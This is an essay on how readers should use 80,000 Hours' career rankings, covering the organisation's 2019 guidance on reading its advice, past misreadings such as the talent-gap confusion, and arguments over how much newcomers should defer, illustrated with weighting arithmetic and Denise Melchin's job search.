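# How to use 80,000 Hours' career rankings: its own guidance and the debate over deference

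## What 80,000 Hours tells readers about its own advice

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and publishes its findings for free. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011, after they gave a lecture on choosing a career that led several audience members to change their plans. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had given one-to-one advice to more than 7,500 people, and over 3,000 had said it led them to change their career plans significantly. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation.

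The organisation considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. People in EA tend to believe that ways of helping differ in effectiveness far more than most people suppose. Todd thinks some career options might have more than a hundred times the impact of others. If that is even roughly right, it is very important to know which ones, so 80,000 Hours ranks them. Its problem ranking orders world problems by how much good an additional person can do by working on them, based on how important each problem is, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how few people already work on it. Risks from advanced AI have ranked first since 2016. A second list names priority paths, the types of career with the highest potential impact. 80,000 Hours also offers articles, career reviews, a podcast, a job board and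 an advising service.

In April 2020 80,000 Hours published a description of the services it would and would not provide, and a community organiser replied that it should be more impartial between causes. Todd answered that dropping the ranking of causes would remove one of the most informative parts of its advice. He may well be right, but the ranking is also the part that readers remember best and can most easily apply to someone it doesn't suit.

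### How readers misread the earlier advice

The earliest problem came from earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors taken from 80,000 Hours' regular reviews, staff recall finding at an EA conference in San Francisco in August 2014 that many attendees, who were supposed to know them best, saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. The staff thought that only a minority of people should do it. In Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), *#71*, an episode of the organisation's podcast, Todd recalls that the founding lecture argued first for earning to give and then for research, advocacy and government jobs that might do more good. He did not earn to give himself, and turned down an offer from an investment firm so that he could run 80,000 Hours. The press focused on the first half of the lecture. The organisation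 later published a post to correct the impression, but the correction also spread further than intended.

80,000 Hours' advice on career capital also misled some readers. The term covers the skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options, and the 2016 career guide urged readers to build it early. Some of the most engaged readers concluded that they should go into consulting, software engineering or tech entrepreneurship. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours said these were rarely the best first steps for someone focused on its top problems, because consulting builds flexible capital, useful in many fields, when capital specific to the problem would usually be worth more. But the site had encouraged the readers' conclusion. It had put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a ranked list of careers, and its career quiz kept suggesting them. Staff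 promised a clarifying article for January 2018, but they drafted two and published neither that year, so the old page continued to give the same impression.

80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths*, from November 2019, reports that even after the organisation had corrected its advice, many advisees still thought consulting was the best start to a career and stopped looking for alternatives once they had an offer. 80,000 Hours has never called consulting a bad choice, and its *Management consulting* review still recommends it to people with strong academic records who are unsure of their long-term plans or have no high-impact alternative immediately available. Readers who look only at a list can easily miss these conditions.

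The phrase "talent gaps" caused more pain, because people acted on it by applying for jobs. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours had argued that many problems lacked people more than money. Some readers took this to mean that a capable person would easily find work. In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (November 2018), 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame and explained why the inference fails. Fields lack specific skills, and a post stays empty because few people have the combination it needs, so a gap can be evidence that most people cannot easily help. A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept 3% to 30%, which still means rejecting most applicants. The confusion persisted in February 2026, when a commenter in the EA Forum thread *80,000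 Hours says we need more people* asked why the call for people so far exceeded the supply of jobs.

The 2019 review listed another, related mistake. People in EA were concentrating on jobs at EA organisations, which were scarce, even though academia, policy and relevant companies could take far more people, according to the 2018 article. 80,000 Hours responded by releasing podcast episodes on other routes and expanding its job board. Nearly all of the board's growth came from vacancies outside EA.

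Nobody knows how many readers made these mistakes. The reviews rely mostly on what staff noticed at conferences, in advising calls and on the EA Forum, where they meet the most committed readers. The closest thing to a measurement is an informal poll from early 2020, in which several highly engaged community members overestimated, by a factor of two to five, how much staff valued AI careers relative to other work on the long-term future. Casual readers may have been no more accurate.

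### The guidance of November 2019

In *Advice on how to read our advice*, Todd (2019) tried to correct how people read the site as a whole, after earlier posts had each addressed a single misunderstanding. 80,000 Hours lists the article as published on 11 November 2019 and edited on 13 October 2025, an edit date it also gives for many other pages, and its About page still directs readers to the article. In the 2019 version, Todd begins by explaining that the site's advice is fallible. Its positions change because the world changes, as when a neglected problem attracts attention and extra people become less valuable there. They also change because staff learn things, such as the arguments for working on AI policy, which they had not known five years earlier. Sometimes the analysis was simply wrong. Choosing a career for impact is complicated and little studied, and Todd thought it hard ever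 to be more than about 70% confident in an answer.

Todd gave no method for the 70% figure, and no record of checked predictions supports it, so it is best read as an honest judgement about the state of the subject. A recommendation to enter a career path depends on at least two claims, that the problem is among the most pressing and that the path is a good way to work on it. If each independently had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 49%. Such advice can still be the best available. Todd asked readers to weigh it alongside their own earlier views and those of other advisers, in proportion to the evidence behind each, and never to act on it without question.

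Even correct advice misleads some people, because readers start from different mistakes. Job seekers who overrate their chances need better back-up plans, while those who underrate them should try for something harder. In 2019, a long-standing reader might have needed to hear the case against earning to give, while a newcomer had probably never heard the case for it. Advice to "focus more on career capital" would have helped some readers and harmed others. Todd asked readers to work out which way they already lean and correct for it.

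I doubt that is easy

 to do alone, since an applicant who overrates their chances may overrate their self-knowledge as well. Todd's practical suggestion gets round the difficulty better than the request does: apply for "stretch" jobs that seem out of reach and prepare back-up options at the same time, which should work out tolerably whichever way a person errs.

Todd's main point in the article is that 80,000 Hours cannot offer a ranking of the best careers that holds for everyone. Even where path A has a higher priority than path B, there are almost always plenty of people who could succeed at A but should choose B. The right choice often depends on details no general article could include, such as whether the supervisor would be a good mentor or whether the job offers room to advance. Some paths are also closed to some people from the start. Someone born in Germany cannot plan a career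 around becoming a Chinese diplomat, however useful that would be.

Readers should therefore treat the listed paths as a source of ideas, draw up a personal shortlist and then narrow it down. On the podcast they recorded the same month, Wiblin and colleagues describe how to do this. A person first decides which problems seem most pressing, asks what is holding back progress on them, and lists long-term options that might help. They then consider their personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do in the job compared with others who might do it, and whether to build career capital first. They investigate any remaining doubts with small tests, starting with those that take the least time and effort, such as talking to people in the job, and moving on to trial work or an application. Todd gives the example of an academic who had thought at length about a year's sabbatical in another place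 without considering a week's visit. For the final choice, Todd generally favours the option that would do the most good if things went well, with a clear back-up plan and a review about once a year.

A good shortlist can include careers far from those on the site's lists. One advisee, a magician with a realistic chance of a national television show in India, was considering consulting instead, partly because of what 80,000 Hours had written about it. Staff had no plans to add "magician" to the recommended careers, but they thought magic would build more career capital than consulting. A television show would be a more impressive achievement than a consulting job, and the magician would learn about the media and build an audience in a very important country.

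The ranking still matters. In the same conversation, Robert Wiblin, then the director of research, complained that people also make the opposite mistake. They believe that one problem is ten times more valuable to work on than another, then take a job working on the less valuable one because it came up sooner or suited them slightly better. Todd held that a strong enough fit can outweigh a path's lower general promise, which leaves open how strong the fit must be.

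The magician example also shows why a path's absence from the site is weak evidence about its merit. Staff had not had time to look at many careers, and they left out others that would suit an individual but not the audience as a whole. Todd admitted that readers could take these omissions as judgments. Labelling each article with the sort of person it suits would help, but staff often could not tell what makes someone a good fit, and they did not want to put off people who might have succeeded. They offered one-to-one advice instead, which takes a lot of staff time. In 2020 80,000 Hours expected to advise 200 to 300 people, at three or four hours each, and could speak to only about a fifth of those who applied, so everyone else had to adapt the general advice to their own circumstances.

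Readers also had to notice which pages were out of date. In 2019 the site had hundreds of pages and two or three people working on research, so Todd told readers to trust older articles less and to prefer the newer one where two conflicted. Articles can also conflict because their authors disagree. Core pages gave views that almost all the staff shared, while an offhand remark on the podcast might be one person's opinion. The staff has since grown from just over ten people to more than 50, and the organisation has had to settle its views more formally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles*, one person now gathers views from inside and outside the organisation before it decides its position on the most pressing problems or the most promising careers. There is no formula for combining these views, so the published order is a judgement call, and some staff would have chosen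 a different one.

How much of the advice carries over depends on who is reading. Todd wrote for people with a degree, mostly in rich English-speaking countries, who want impartial impact to be the main aim of their career and like an analytical approach. The priority paths were for the unusually ambitious and high-achieving among them. General methods for making decisions travel well beyond that group, while recommendations of particular jobs need more caution. The plan of April 2020 put a number on the target: at least half of the organisation's effort would go to English speakers aged 20 to 35 with perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in a priority path. Someone at the bottom of that range would fail nineteen times in twenty, so a reader can belong to the intended audience for a path and still be unlikely to make it. That is a good reason to take the talk of back-up plans literally.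 (The age range has since widened to 18 to 45.)

At the end of the article, Todd said that most 80,000 Hours staff treat impact as one important goal among several and are content to do things that do not maximise it. Readers could easily infer that staff think nothing else should count, because 80,000 Hours writes about impact. Even someone with no other goal would need a career they could sustain. People new to these ideas often take several years to work out what to do about them, and Todd advised them to look for the best next step available, without comparing themselves with others.

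### Errors that advisers and funder might share

The 2019 warnings mostly concern mistakes that readers or employers can be expected to notice, such as outdated pages or crowded career paths. On its current research page, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it would probably struggle to discover and correct a deep mistake in its basic worldview. Most of its external advisers share that worldview, and many share its emphasis on future generations and on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, also produces research that it often draws on, and it collaborates with Forethought, a research nonprofit that MacAskill helped to set up.

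This weakens one of the safeguards in Todd's article. Consulting other advisers protects a reader only to the extent that those advisers could have reached a different answer, and the organisation tests its central positions partly by surveying generalists who share its values. Their agreement is some evidence that the reasoning from those values is sound, but much weaker evidence for the values themselves or for assumptions the whole group adopted together. The organisation partly guards against this by seeking critical feedback, encouraging disagreement among staff, and allowing for specialists' tendency to think their own field important.

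People close to 80,000 Hours have caught serious errors. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), interviewed some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its biggest successes. Several said it had played a much smaller role than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Cotra could find this out by asking people what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, but interviews like these couldn't settle whether the interests of future generations should outrank global health today.

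## How a general ranking should affect one person's choice

Most readers cannot work out for themselves whether helping future generations should rank above improving global health today, so they have to decide how much to rely on people who have studied the question. Even a correct ranking does not determine which path a particular person should choose, so readers have to decide that separately.

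### Combining two estimates

Suppose a reader and 80,000 Hours each estimate how much good an average person does in some path. Each estimate has a standard error, which is roughly its typical distance from the truth. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is a precision-weighted average, in which each estimate counts in proportion to one divided by the square of its standard error. The organisation's share of the weight is then

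r² / (r² + h²),

where r is the reader's standard error and h is the organisation's. The numbers that follow are only illustrative. If the reader's standard error is 4 and the organisation's is 2, the organisation gets 16/20, or 80%, of the weight. A reader who had put the path's value at 5, where 80,000 Hours put it at 10, should settle on 9.

The reader, however, is better placed than 80,000 Hours to judge their own fit for a path, because they have decades of evidence about what they are good at and the organisation has usually never met them. If the standard error is 1 for the reader's estimate and 3 for the organisation's, the organisation's estimate gets 10% of the weight. If the reader then rates their fit at 3 out of 10 and the organisation would guess 6 for a typical member of its audience, the combined estimate is 3.3. A reader who follows 80,000 Hours closely on which paths matter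 can therefore sensibly almost ignore it when judging which path suits them.

Nobody knows the real standard errors, and the formula's conditions often don't hold. A reader who learned about a path mainly from the site will share many of its errors. If the two sets of errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.5, the reader's own estimate should get no weight, because it would add nothing to the site's more accurate one. Possible bias, by contrast, reduces the weight the site's estimate should get. If the reader thinks a flaw in the organisation's worldview could easily have moved its estimate by 5, up or down, the estimate's squared error rises from 4 to 29 and its weight falls from 80% to 36%. The 5 is a guess, but so is the zero that a reader assumes by trusting the ranking completely.

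Errors also build up over a series of decisions. Someone who takes a particular job because of the ranking relies on three judgements: that the problem is right, that the path is right, and that this role is a good place to start. If each independently has Todd's 70% chance of being right, all three are right only 34% of the time. The figure would be higher if the judgements tended to be right or wrong together, and a person can still do a lot of good in the second-best role on the second-best problem. But readers mostly have to judge the role for themselves, because that judgement concerns a specific employer and vacancy.

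### Four views of deference

Deference means adopting someone else's conclusion because they hold it, without having checked the reasons. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on global catastrophic biological risks, defends a very strong form of it. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. They discuss a tree until neither has anything to add, and Adam still thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak, while Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knew only that they were equally reliable would say 60%, and over thousands of such trees would be more accurate than by always siding with either one. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks each should move to 60% too. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since his original estimate already reflected them. When the other person is a real expert, Lewis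 compares one's own opinion to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock.

The argument is strong where its conditions hold, and it is consistent with the weighting formula, which gives equal weights when errors are equal. But Lewis doesn't apply it to matters on which a person is their own best authority. If Adam works best listening to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, neither gains by compromising. Job fit is partly a matter of this kind. Lewis also suggests that it may be better to wait a while after changing one's mind before acting on a large decision that is hard to reverse, and he gives career choice as the example.

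Deciding whom to defer to is much harder. No established profession ranks the world's problems. 80,000 Hours has a claim to expertise, but so do development economists, moral philosophers and the specialists in each field, and they would not produce the same list. *Ingroup Deference*, an EA Forum essay, opens with the view that, to a first approximation, it makes no sense for people in EA to defer to each other. Someone might be more reliable for having spent ten years on a question, but not for belonging to the same movement.

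John Halstead agrees that most people should defer more than they do, but he thinks experts can go wrong in predictable ways, with many relying heavily on published studies and too little on theory and common sense. In January 2021 the British government decided to allow up to 12 weeks between two doses of a COVID vaccine, so that more people could have a first dose sooner. The British Medical Association and the World Health Organization opposed this because the trial had tested a gap of 21 days. Halstead argues that what was already known about vaccines made a sharp loss of protection very unlikely, and later evidence supported this. He would defer to experts on what the published evidence shows, then treat that as one input among several.

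Halstead also thinks the quality of someone's argument should affect how far to trust them. If two people seem equally reliable about sleeping pills and one then argues from homeopathy, that person deserves less trust on the subject. A commenter described this as deferring to experts except when you know their reasoning and can see where it went wrong, and Halstead thought that reasonable. The exception is easy to misuse, because people often reject arguments they have never read. Halstead had criticised health authorities for saying that masks did not work, but another commenter pointed out that the World Health Organization had recommended masks for people with symptoms. Someone who dismisses the problem ranking after looking only at the order of the list could make the same mistake.

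Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, cares less about how much people defer than whether they know they are deferring. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, the word "sorry" tells the program to accept a step without proof for now and check the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in the reasons for their actions. He accepted the case for AI safety research after hearing a short argument. He still thinks the conclusion was right, but he later realised that the argument skipped several objections, such as the possibility that it was too early to do useful technical work.

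A reader who accepts AI's place at the top of the ranking could write out the argument in the same way. They might find that they have read the case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, are relying on 80,000 Hours for the claim that extra people can reduce the risk, and have no evidence yet that they could help reduce it themselves. Writing this out takes an afternoon and shows them what new information should change their mind. Shlegeris does not expect everyone to fill every gap, and would be happy for someone in an operations job to rely on other people's reasoning.

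Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), proposes in *Independent impressions* that people keep track of two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe on the evidence they have examined, before adjusting for what others think. An all-things-considered belief includes that adjustment. Aird is willing to report either, says which one he is reporting, and acts on his all-things-considered belief. Reporting independent impressions helps to prevent information cascades, in which people copy earlier judgements until agreement among many people provides little independent evidence. For instance, Aird's independent impression was that people concerned with existential risk should give more priority to the danger of a permanent dystopia. Few others who had thought about it agreed, so he gave the idea less weight in his career decisions than his own reasoning suggested.

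A commenter called xccf replied that people should choose careers based on their independent impressions instead. If everyone acts on their own view, the community spreads across problems roughly in line with its members' combined opinion. If everyone acts on the same blended belief, they may crowd into the most likely scenario. People also understand their own reasons better and may find the work more motivating. MichaelA accepted the last two points but not the first, because people's skills differ so much. If Alice thinks X matters most and Bob thinks Y does, but they trust each other's judgement and Alice is far better suited to Y, it may be best by both their standards for Alice to work on Y and Bob on X.

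I think Aird is right about the choice of field, but xccf's point about understanding matters more once a person has started work. Someone who enters a field on another person's advice may pick a job in it that does nothing to serve the reason for that advice. They would find out only by asking, and people who defer have less reason to ask. Aird himself did not want readers to conclude that everyone should simply do what 80,000 Hours says.

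### From a path's value to a person's contribution

A reader who has rough values for the paths can multiply each path's average value by how well they would do in it relative to the average person there. Suppose the average person contributes 10 in path A and 6 in path B. Someone who would do half as well as average in A and one and a half times as well as average in B would contribute 5 in A and 9 in B, so they should choose B, even though A is correctly ranked first.

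In general, B is the better choice if the factor by which the person is better at B is larger than the factor by which A is more valuable on average. Here the person is three times as good at B, and A is only 1.67 times as valuable. If A were instead worth 100 times as much as B, at 600 to B's 6, the same person would contribute 300 in A and 9 in B. They would have to be more than 100 times as good at B as at A for B to be the better choice, and hardly anyone is. So people who argue about whether to follow the ranking or their strengths mostly disagree, often without saying so, about how much the options differ in value.

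80,000 Hours has published advice that seems to support both sides. It titles one article *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* and argues in another that career options can differ a hundredfold. Yet in his 2019 guidance, Todd says that being better at path B can easily make B the best choice, which would be wrong if every pair of paths differed a hundredfold.

The two positions are compatible if the hundredfold gap is between the best and worst options, and those on a sensible shortlist are closer in value. If ten paths cover a hundredfold range in equal proportional steps, each is about 1.7 times as valuable as the next, almost exactly the gap between A and B in the first example. A person three times as good at a lower path should be willing to drop two places for it, but not three. Real paths won't be evenly spaced, and if the top one is far ahead of the rest,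 fit counts for less. Still, this suggests that it is reasonable to use the ranking to rule out options near the bottom and fit to choose among those near the top.

Very large ratios also call for caution because they are probably overestimates. When someone ranks many options by uncertain estimates, the top option's true lead tends to be smaller than its measured lead, since errors in its favor probably helped it come first. Even a reader who gives 80,000 Hours 80% of the weight in judging a path's value should not treat its largest numbers as exact.

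The multiplication also assumes that the person adds to the field, but they may be taking a job that someone else would have done. If a person at half the average performance displaces an average one, the job produces 5 instead of 10. The displaced candidate will do something useful elsewhere, which makes up part of the loss. But where good applicants outnumber posts, the multiplication understates the loss from poor fit.

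### People who take the top path as an order

On 80,000 Hours' podcast 80k After Hours, Alex Lawsen, who managed the organisation's career advisers at the time and has since left, describes people who skip this step. They see technical AI safety research at number one and conclude that they have to do it. Some keep trying for years despite a terrible fit. Others correctly rule themselves out and then decide that they are no good at anything. Lawsen calls this a disadvantage of having ranked lists at all.

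A subtler version affects people who have already chosen the right field. In an example from the time of GPT-4, Lawsen imagines a very fast programmer who hears that the most valuable safety work is close to philosophy, and so tries to become a philosopher. He thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would be equally good at both, and expects the difference in ability to be large. He argues that many people are fairly good at maths and programming, so the field lacks people who are excellent at a specific thing. Lawsen concedes that someone who is only slightly better at one path should perhaps take the other if it is far more valuable. This is the same rule as in the arithmetic above, but he adds that differences in fit are usually the bigger factor.

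Lawsen bases the claim on advising experience and offers no measurements. Advisers mostly talk to people choosing between several promising options, often within one field, where the differences in average value are likely to be smallest. His judgement may be right for them but wrong for someone choosing between AI policy and a job with almost no social value.

Lawsen also argues that people are good at different things, so we should ask who is best placed to do what. Filling the best path with the best people, the second with the next best, and so on could work only if ability were a single quantity. Because people's strengths differ, failing at the top path is weak evidence of how someone would do in the others.

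A person who would be excellent at a path may still never get a job in it. Suppose someone would perform at the average level in both A, worth 10, and B, worth 6, but has only a 5% chance of getting into A. If trying for A meant giving up B, the attempt would be worth 0.5, and they should take B. If B stays open, trying for A first is worth 5% of 10 plus 95% of 6, or 6.2. The gain of 0.2 would justify spending a little over a year of a 40-year career on the attempt, but not five years. If A were instead worth 100 times as much as B, even a 5% chance at A would be worth 30, five times as much as B for certain. So how long to persist, as well as where to aim, depends on the size of the gap, and a good back-up plan is worth most when the gap is modest.

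The attempt also has to be a real test. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lawsen, joined the research organisation Rethink Priorities after being turned down for a research job at 80,000 Hours. She was advised to try hard to excel and to treat anything less as valuable information. Instead, she hid early drafts and delayed publishing so nobody could tell her the work was poor. The job went fairly well, but she learned little from that about whether she should stay in research. Lawsen would set a higher bar, doing very well and enjoying it, and would have people who lack confidence also use evidence from colleagues and managers. In the weighting formula, a test like this reduces the reader's standard error on their own fit, and it can do so in months.

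### When general advice reaches the wrong reader

Todd's 2019 guidance cites two essays that are more sceptical of general advice than 80,000 Hours is. In the first, *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, the psychiatrist Alexander (2014) worries that advice mostly reaches the people who need it least. For example, dreamers read books about following their dreams, and cautious people read books about financial security. Alexander suggests considering the opposite of a piece of advice if about as many people need the opposite as need the advice, and the reader chose the source that offers it.

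Whether advice harms its readers depends heavily on the first condition. Suppose half of all people take too many risks and half take too few, and the risk-takers are three times as likely to read a blog that praises risk. Three quarters of its readers should then take fewer risks, so the blog harms most of them. But if only one person in ten takes too many risks, they make up just a quarter of the readers, and the advice is right for the rest. Nobody has comparable figures for 80,000 Hours' audience, so readers can't tell which way to adjust just from being part of it. Alexander also doubts that literally reversing advice would work, since some advice, such as avoiding Russian roulette, is right for nearly everyone. He exempts feedback directed at a particular person.

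Alexander's test suits advice about how much of something to do, such as how ambitious to be or how long to spend on career capital, but not the problem ranking. The claim that AI risk is large has no sensible "opposite", and enjoying reading about the risk is no evidence that it is small. Someone who enjoys it may, however, have reason to look harder for the best case against the claim.

Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, makes a deeper objection in *Against Advice*. She distinguishes instructions, which help a person reach a goal they already have, from coaching, which changes what they value and takes long acquaintance. Advice, in her sense, is an attempt to coach someone as briefly as one gives instructions, and she argues that it ends up empty. Her example is the novelist Margaret Atwood, who told aspiring writers to write every day and admitted that she did not do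 so herself. What a learner needs depends on their strengths and weaknesses, which only someone who knows them can see.

If Callard is right, much of the ranking is still useful, because most of it is closer to instructions. Someone who already wants to help as many people as possible can use the information that a problem is large and neglected, just as a traveller can use directions. The objection applies more strongly to "become an AI safety researcher", because following that recommendation means taking on a new way of working and perhaps new values at a stranger's suggestion. One-to-one advising only partly answers the objection. Three or four hours is enough to correct a bad plan, but it provides far less than the shared history Callard has in mind, and a good manager or teacher will know more about a person's fit than an adviser can.

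Callard allows that people can sometimes help those they have never met. For example, she was still finding new meaning in an image from one of Atwood's novels after almost thirty years. Accounts of other people's careers can help a reader in a similar way, but Callard warns against using them as templates, because the people they describe were not copying anyone else's career.

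## Whether newcomers defer too much, and why

Over-deferring means giving someone's conclusion more weight than their reliability on the question warrants. For example, a reader would over-defer by letting 80,000 Hours decide what they are good at. Many people in EA think newcomers over-defer. Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how it can happen.

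### Denise Melchin's job search

Melchin had always wanted to be a researcher until she found EA in 2012, a few months before starting university. During a mathematics degree in Germany, she put much of her effort into volunteering for EA, mostly community building and helping to make large grants. She stopped trying for good grades, which seemed unnecessary because she was going to work at an EA organisation anyway. Around 2014 or 2015 she also gave up political work, because she had the impression that people in EA did not think it valuable. Some of her former political colleagues have since done very well.

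In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs, all at EA organisations. She reached the last stage four times but got no job. Five employers rejected her, and she withdrew from one process. The seventh, Open Philanthropy, offered her a three-month trial but could not provide a visa. People in EA thought so highly of that trial that she had expected being offered it to more or less end her job search. In 2019 she worked part-time as a research assistant, with no path to a secure job. She was unemployed or underemployed for more than two years. She then applied for ordinary graduate jobs, and in January 2020 she started as an entry-level data analyst in the UK Civil Service. She had been so miserable that she cried every week, but her mood improved almost overnight, and by November she had been promoted and was managing people.

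A commenter who made about 30 applications in 2019 got two offers, or about one for every fifteen applications. Someone with that chance each time would get no offers from seven applications 62% of the time. Melchin's results from so few applications were therefore weak evidence about her ability, though she spent a long time wondering whether something was seriously wrong with her.

She blames the community's version of the advice more than 80,000 Hours' text. Until 2015 she had been ready to earn to give, work in advocacy or go into academia. Then people around her began repeating that EA was short of talent, and she assumed she would work at an EA organisation. She thinks that if she had paid more attention to 80,000 Hours' writing, she would have noticed its advice to keep her options open and have back-up plans. She had also absorbed warnings that careless new projects could do harm,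 and concluded that if she couldn't trust her judgement to start a project, she couldn't trust it to choose a job. One commenter thought many people copy 80,000 Hours' caution in this way without sharing the reason for it, which is that a mistake in published career advice can affect thousands of people. Most individual decisions don't carry that risk.

In a later comment, Melchin doubted that her mistake had been deferring too much. She had deferred to a vague authority, "the community", on the vague question of what she should be doing. She would still defer to 80,000 Hours on which roles in a field are promising, after reading the relevant pages and checking with a couple of people who work there. But no panel of experts was investigating which jobs she might excel at. If she is right, simply telling newcomers to defer less is poor advice, because they might stop deferring on questions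 where it helps.

Some commenters asked what would have happened to people like Melchin without 80,000 Hours. One argued that even badly garbled versions of its advice are better than what ordinary graduates get, which is no guidance except from companies trying to recruit them. Another objected that people who act on 80,000 Hours' advice are unusually altruistic and might already have been heading for policy, research or the non-profit sector. Melchin's history supports this objection, since she had political contacts and several other plans before she narrowed her search. Her husband commented that the talent message had probably set her career back by about two years for no gain, but he praised how seriously 80,000 Hours takes its mistakes.

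The first commenter accepted that the advice had gone wrong in individual cases but thought its average effect was good. That may well be true, but people can give advice too much weight even when it leaves most of them better off.

(By 2023 Melchin had raised her pay by about 135% and thought that her donations did far more good than her work in the Civil Service.)

### Why the caveats get lost

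80,000 Hours had published the qualifications that Melchin missed. One likely reason readers retain the recommendations but not the rest is that job titles are easy to remember. A reader can picture being an "AI policy researcher" and apply for the job, whereas advice to list options and test them on a small scale leaves the reader with work to do. Brenton Mayer, then at 80,000 Hours, acknowledged in November 2019 that people are particularly drawn to a concrete list of top options, and that staff had no great answer to this.

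Richard Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, argues that accurate articles could never have been enough, because newcomers also notice whom the community admires. He points out that earning to give became uncool without any leading figure in EA explicitly disparaging it. The people who give out money and advice in EA tend to work at EA organisations. They are older and better connected, they believe in these jobs, and they don't want to criticise their friends' employers. Young people like this group and want to stay in it. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as possible. More applicants make its jobs more selective and so more prestigious, and later applicants assume that so many others cannot be wrong.

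Ngo had picked up a false belief in the same way. While looking for work, he was convinced that getting into AI safety would be easy. He couldn't recall reading this in any 80,000 Hours article and thought he had got it mostly from the students around him, so he spreads the blame across the movement. He admits that many of the post's claims are unsubstantiated. Still, careless reading alone would not explain why people who had spent hundreds of hours discussing careers were mistaken, whereas social status would.

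Advice also loses its qualifications as people repeat it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a collection of unattributed interviews about the organisation's biggest flaws, one person complains that staff write as though everybody will read the whole article and any later correction, when most people take away little more than the headline. If each person who passes on some advice includes its main qualification four times in five, the qualification survives five retellings about a third of the time. Corrections are passed on in the same way, so a blunt one can create a new misunderstanding, and 80,000 Hours has sometimes chosen milder steps for that reason.

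Tpperman (2024), in *There is No EA Sorting Hat*, guesses that people defer about careers out of a habit they learned from giving to charity. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, can send thousands of donors to the same charity because £100 does the same good whoever gives it, but the value of a job depends on who does it. A donor can also stop thinking once the money has gone, whereas someone in a job has to keep deciding what to work on, so they need their own idea of what would help. Tpperman admits to having once treated five minutes of advice from an 80,000 Hours employee, over a beer, as a sign of being on the right path.

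Introductory discussions in EA may also encourage newcomers to defer. A university organiser who replied to Melchin described hearing the experts' estimates from the start, instead of first making their own and comparing. The organiser said people were free to disagree, but everyone more or less knew which answer the facilitator wanted.

Some of this deference is a sensible response to limited time. *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice and Job Search* (2025) is a compilation by a job-seeker who needed over a year to understand how people in EA disagree about building a career. A final-year student can't wait that long before applying for anything.

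### What ten agreeing friends are worth

Relying on the community would be safer if its members had reached their views separately. Suppose ten friends all tell a newcomer that an EA organisation is the best place to start a career. If this is an information cascade, the first friend has read an article and the rest have mostly copied one another. If n people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of

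n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For ten friends and a correlation of 0.9 this is 10/9.1, or about 1.1. A hundred friends would also be worth about 1.1, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ.

A newcomer who overlooks this can give their own judgment too little weight. Suppose the newcomer and each of ten friends have a standard error of 4, and the newcomer's errors are independent of the friends'. Under the weighting formula for combining two estimates, the friends together deserve 91% of the weight if their errors are independent of each other, but only 52% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. A newcomer who mistakes the second group for the first gives their own estimate 9% of the weight instead of 48%. Nobody has measured the real correlation in EA groups, but even at 0.5, the ten friends would be worth only 1.8 independent people.

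The same discount applies to testimony about deference. Melchin commented on a draft of Ngo's post, and Ngo later commented on a draft of hers, so their agreement that the community distorts career advice is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

Asking people for their reasons helps, because people can reach the same conclusion from different evidence. A commenter on Melchin's post gave the example of a grant that is the best choice only if the problem is serious and the charity is the best one working on it. The two claims are independent, and each starts with a 50% chance of being true. Alice and Bob have evidence that raises the first to 90%, and Carol has evidence that raises the second to 90%. All three would put the chance that the grant is best at 45%. Combining Bob's evidence with Carol's gives 81%, but combining Bob's with Alice's cannot give more than 50%, because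 neither has evidence about the charity. Someone who hears only the three 45% estimates cannot tell these cases apart.

Another commenter replied that nobody has time to trace everyone's reasons, and that it would be wasteful to ignore a reliable person's opinion just because the reasons are unclear. That is a fair point for a grantmaker with dozens of opinions to weigh, but someone choosing a first job can usually question three or four people about their reasons.

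### A narrow service with a wide readership

Newcomers might also defer less if they knew who the advice was for. In 2018 an EA Forum user called lexande argued that 80,000 Hours suited few of the people whom EA groups were sending to it. The careers it recommended most were so competitive, lexande wrote, that the great majority of people who tried for them would end up on their back-up plans, yet the site gave little concrete advice about those plans. Its examples of a last resort included moving in with one's parents and going back to a summer job at a deli, but lexande objected that not everyone has parents they can move in with and that the deli might not be hiring. lexande also complained that career reviews rated the ease of getting into a field from 1 to 5 without explaining what the numbers meant, and reported that many friends had come away from the site demoralised.

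Staff replied that 80,000 Hours could either give broad advice on doing good to a large share of graduates or look for the smaller number of people able to fill the scarcest roles in the most pressing problems. They had chosen the narrower mission because they expected it to do more good and nobody else was attempting it, but they conceded that they had not yet made this clear to the community. They were sorry to have discouraged people, but said that other readers had become more motivated and that nobody had the evidence for one commenter's claim that a "huge fraction" came away demoralised.

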